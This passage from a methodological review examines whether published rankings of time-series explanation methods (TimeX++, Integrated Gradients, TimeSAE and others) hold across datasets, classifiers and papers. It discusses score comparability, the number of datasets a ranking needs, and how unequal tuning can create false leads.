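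The variation persists with newer methods. *TimeSliver* compares explanations on animal sounds, sleep recordings (EEG) and FordA, using its keep-only test with retraining. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of steps kept, up to 100 percent.

| Dataset | Random ranking | Integrated Gradients | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 67.9 | 63.7 | 73.2 |
| Sleep EEG | 62.7 | 83.2 | 74.1 |
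| FordA | 73.9 | 93.7 | 87.9 |

Integrated Gradients does worse than a random ranking on the sound dataset but clearly beats TimeX++ on the other two. Because of the retraining, these scores are weak evidence of faithfulness, but they do show that which of the two methods scores higher can depend on the dataset.

TimeX++'s lead also varies across synthetic datasets with planted patterns. On LowVar, *TimeSliver* reports an AUPRC of 0.95 for TimeX++ and 0.73 for Integrated Gradients. On FreqSum, both methods score 0.59, and a random ranking scores 0.35.

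Huang and colleagues offer one explanation, concluding that TimeX and TimeX++ tend to mark outliers. They planted patterns either at the same amplitude as the rest of the series or at a higher one. In one pair of datasets, TimeX++ and Integrated Gradients scored similarly at equal amplitude, with AUPRCs of 0.368 and 0.363. At higher amplitude, TimeX++ rose to 0.639 and Integrated Gradients only to 0.436. If TimeX and TimeX++ do favor outliers, their lead on FreqShapes, where the evidence consists of spikes, may not extend to data with less conspicuous patterns. Conspicuous spikes can't fully explain TimeX++'s performance, though, because it also does well on LowVar, where the pattern is a stretch of low variance.

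The broadest test of a retrained method is Huang and colleagues' own keep-only test on 112 UCR datasets, where ShapeX had the best average. They also publish the winner on each dataset, since a method can have the best average and still lose on many datasets. Every series has a single channel and every classifier is a Transformer, so the test supports a claim about many datasets, but not about multivariate data or other networks.

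### Changing the classifier

Oublal and colleagues appear to have the strongest evidence that one method's lead persists when the classifier changes. They compared eight methods on five datasets with four predictors: a Transformer, PatchTS (which divides a series into patches), and the large pretrained models TimeGPT and Chronos. TimeSAE had the highest AUPRC in 19 of the 20 combinations and tied with TimeX++ in the other.

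However, many of these results differ from one another by a nearly constant factor. On ECG, every method's score with PatchTS is 1.03 times its score with the Transformer, to within 0.002. Switching the network would have to raise the scores of Integrated Gradients, Dynamask and TimeSAE by the same proportion, which is very unlikely for methods that work so differently. The same kind of pattern appears between datasets, as described in the previous section. Until someone reproduces the results, the 20 combinations shouldn't count as 20 separate tests.

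A further experiment used Chronos 2 and Toto, two newer pretrained forecasters, on ETTh1 and EliteLJ. TimeSAE led TimeX++ by 0.117 to 0.129, compared with 0 to 0.032 with the four older predictors on the same datasets. The lead grew mainly because TimeX++ did worse. On ETTh1, for example, its score fell from 0.689 with Chronos to 0.611 with Chronos 2, while TimeSAE's rose from 0.712 to 0.729. Oublal and colleagues present the result as proof that TimeSAE works with any model, but they don't explain why TimeX++ did worse with the newer ones. It may have needed different settings for them.

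A comparison can use several networks without testing whether the gains carry over to other classifiers. *TimeSliver* averages its scores over four networks, but it computes the explanations from Integrated Gradients and TimeX++ for only one of them, a convolutional network. It uses the other three only to score those explanations. Averaging reduces the influence of any one scoring network, but it doesn't show how well either method explains a Transformer.

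Jang and colleagues' hospital results are more useful here because TIMING, Integrated Gradients and TimeX++ ranked in the same order on all three networks, though only on one dataset and by one measure.

Huang and colleagues extend their comparison to recurrent and convolutional networks and to MultiRocket, which computes thousands of features with fixed filters and passes them to a simple linear classifier. MultiRocket is difficult for explainers that need derivatives because some of its features only count how often a filter's output is positive. A small change to the series usually leaves these counts unchanged, so their gradient is zero. ShapeX replaces whole segments and uses the classifier's output, so it can be applied to such a classifier without modification.

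### Comparing scores from different papers

There are so few direct comparisons that readers may want to combine scores from different papers. FreqShapes is the obvious dataset to use because so many papers include it. The table gives the AUPRCs that four papers report for TimeX and TimeX++ on it.

| Paper | Classifier | TimeX | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen and colleagues | Transformer | 0.832 | – |
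| Liu and colleagues | Transformer | 0.832 | 0.891 |
| Ma and colleagues | Transformer | 0.832 | 0.829 |
| Queen and colleagues | convolutional | 0.994 | – |
| Extended version of TimeX++ | convolutional | 0.749 | 0.913 |

With a Transformer, TimeX++ scores 0.059 higher than TimeX in one paper and 0.003 lower in another. With a convolutional network, the two papers' scores for TimeX differ by 0.245, about four times the 0.059 gain.

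The identical TimeX scores don't show that three teams measured the same thing, because Ma and colleagues probably copied the TimeX and Dynamask results and ran TimeX++ themselves. In their table, the AUPRCs of TimeX and Dynamask match the earlier published values on all three synthetic datasets, while those of TimeX++ don't. If they did copy those results, the table compares explanations of different trained classifiers.

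Two networks with the same architecture may use different parts of the same series. If one uses all five spikes in a FreqShapes series and the other uses only two, a faithful explanation of the second will overlap less with the planted mask.

ECG scores vary even more between papers:

| Method | Huang and colleagues | Oublal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.418 | 0.788 |
| Dynamask | 0.328 | 0.310 |
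| TimeX | 0.472 | 0.533 |
| TimeX++ | 0.660 | 0.925 |

Both columns report results for a Transformer, and both papers use the QRS complex as the reference answer. Yet TimeX beats Integrated Gradients in one column and loses to it by 0.255 in the other. Integrated Gradients has no training to tune, so better tuning can't account for the jump in its score, although its baseline could have changed. The data may also differ. Oublal and colleagues cite the standard arrhythmia database in their main text, but their appendix describes an ECG dataset from the UCR archive with 140 time steps.

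Synthetic datasets with the same name can also differ. Queen and colleagues' SeqComb-UV has one channel and 200 steps, whereas Oublal and colleagues list a SeqComb-UV with ten channels and 60 steps.

Even identical scores from different papers may not be comparable. TimeX++ scores 0.76 on SeqComb-MV in both Liu and colleagues' paper and *TimeSliver*. But *TimeSliver* checks only whether an explanation finds the right time steps, while Liu and colleagues also require the right channel. A random ranking therefore scores 0.22 in *TimeSliver* and between 0.025 and 0.05 in Liu and colleagues' paper. On Baer's rescaled measure, where random is 0 and perfect is 1, TimeX++ scores about 0.75 in Liu and colleagues' paper and 0.69 in *TimeSliver*.

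A better way to combine results across papers is to use the difference in results between two methods that the same team ran on the same trained classifier. Even these differences are comparable only if the team tuned both methods to a similar extent.

### How many datasets a ranking needs

Most studies of explanations use between three and seven datasets, while studies comparing time-series classifiers routinely use far more. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion (2025)* describes the usual procedure for comparing classifiers, which ranks them by accuracy on each of 128 UCR datasets and averages the ranks. A diagram then connects any classifiers whose difference isn't statistically significant.

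Ma and colleagues report a higher AUPRC than TimeX++ on all three of their synthetic datasets, but this result would not be unusual if the two methods were equally good. If each method had an even chance of winning on any dataset, one of them would win on all three in a quarter of such comparisons. With six datasets, one would win on all of them about 3 percent of the time.

If the better method sometimes loses, we need many more datasets to rank the methods reliably. The next table gives a rough estimate of how many we need for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, if we count only wins and losses.

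| Share of datasets on which the better method wins | Datasets needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20 |
| 70% | 50 |
| 60% | 190 |

Tests that also use the size of each win can need fewer datasets. But the estimate assumes that the datasets are independent, and many aren't. FordA and FordB come from the same kind of car subsystem, and the SeqComb datasets come from the same generator.

Oublal and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds and used t-tests to check whether TimeSAE's leads were significant. These tests show whether a lead on ECG would persist if someone repeated the ECG experiment, but not whether it would appear on vibration data.

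### How tuning can create a lead

Suppose a team tries ten settings for its own method and runs a competitor once with default settings. Every setting of both methods has a true AUPRC of 0.60, but measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.035. The best of the ten will score about 0.654 on average, giving the team a false lead of 0.054. Averaging each setting over ten seeds reduces the false lead to about 0.017. TimeSAE's leads over TimeX++ in the five shifts are between 0.010 and 0.018.

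This calculation doesn't show that tuning produced TimeSAE's leads. But Oublal and colleagues chose different settings for each dataset, including the dictionary size, the loss weights and the number of passes through the data (100 to 500). They compared explanation scores across dictionary sizes, but don't say whether they used separate data for this. They also argue that TimeSAE is easier to tune than TimeX++, which would make it particularly important to put equal effort into tuning both.

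Mercier and colleagues avoided the problem by not tuning any method, because a user may not know enough about a new dataset to choose the settings. That choice is fair in one sense, but it puts methods that depend on their settings at a disadvantage. Dynamask performed poorly in several of their tests, and they name its settings as a drawback.

Tuning on a known mask is a problem even with separate validation data. A team that planted the patterns in its data can try several settings and keep the one whose explanations best match the mask. A hospital can't do this with its own ECG classifier, because it doesn't know which parts of a heartbeat the classifier uses. The published score describes a method tuned with correct answers that the hospital doesn't have.
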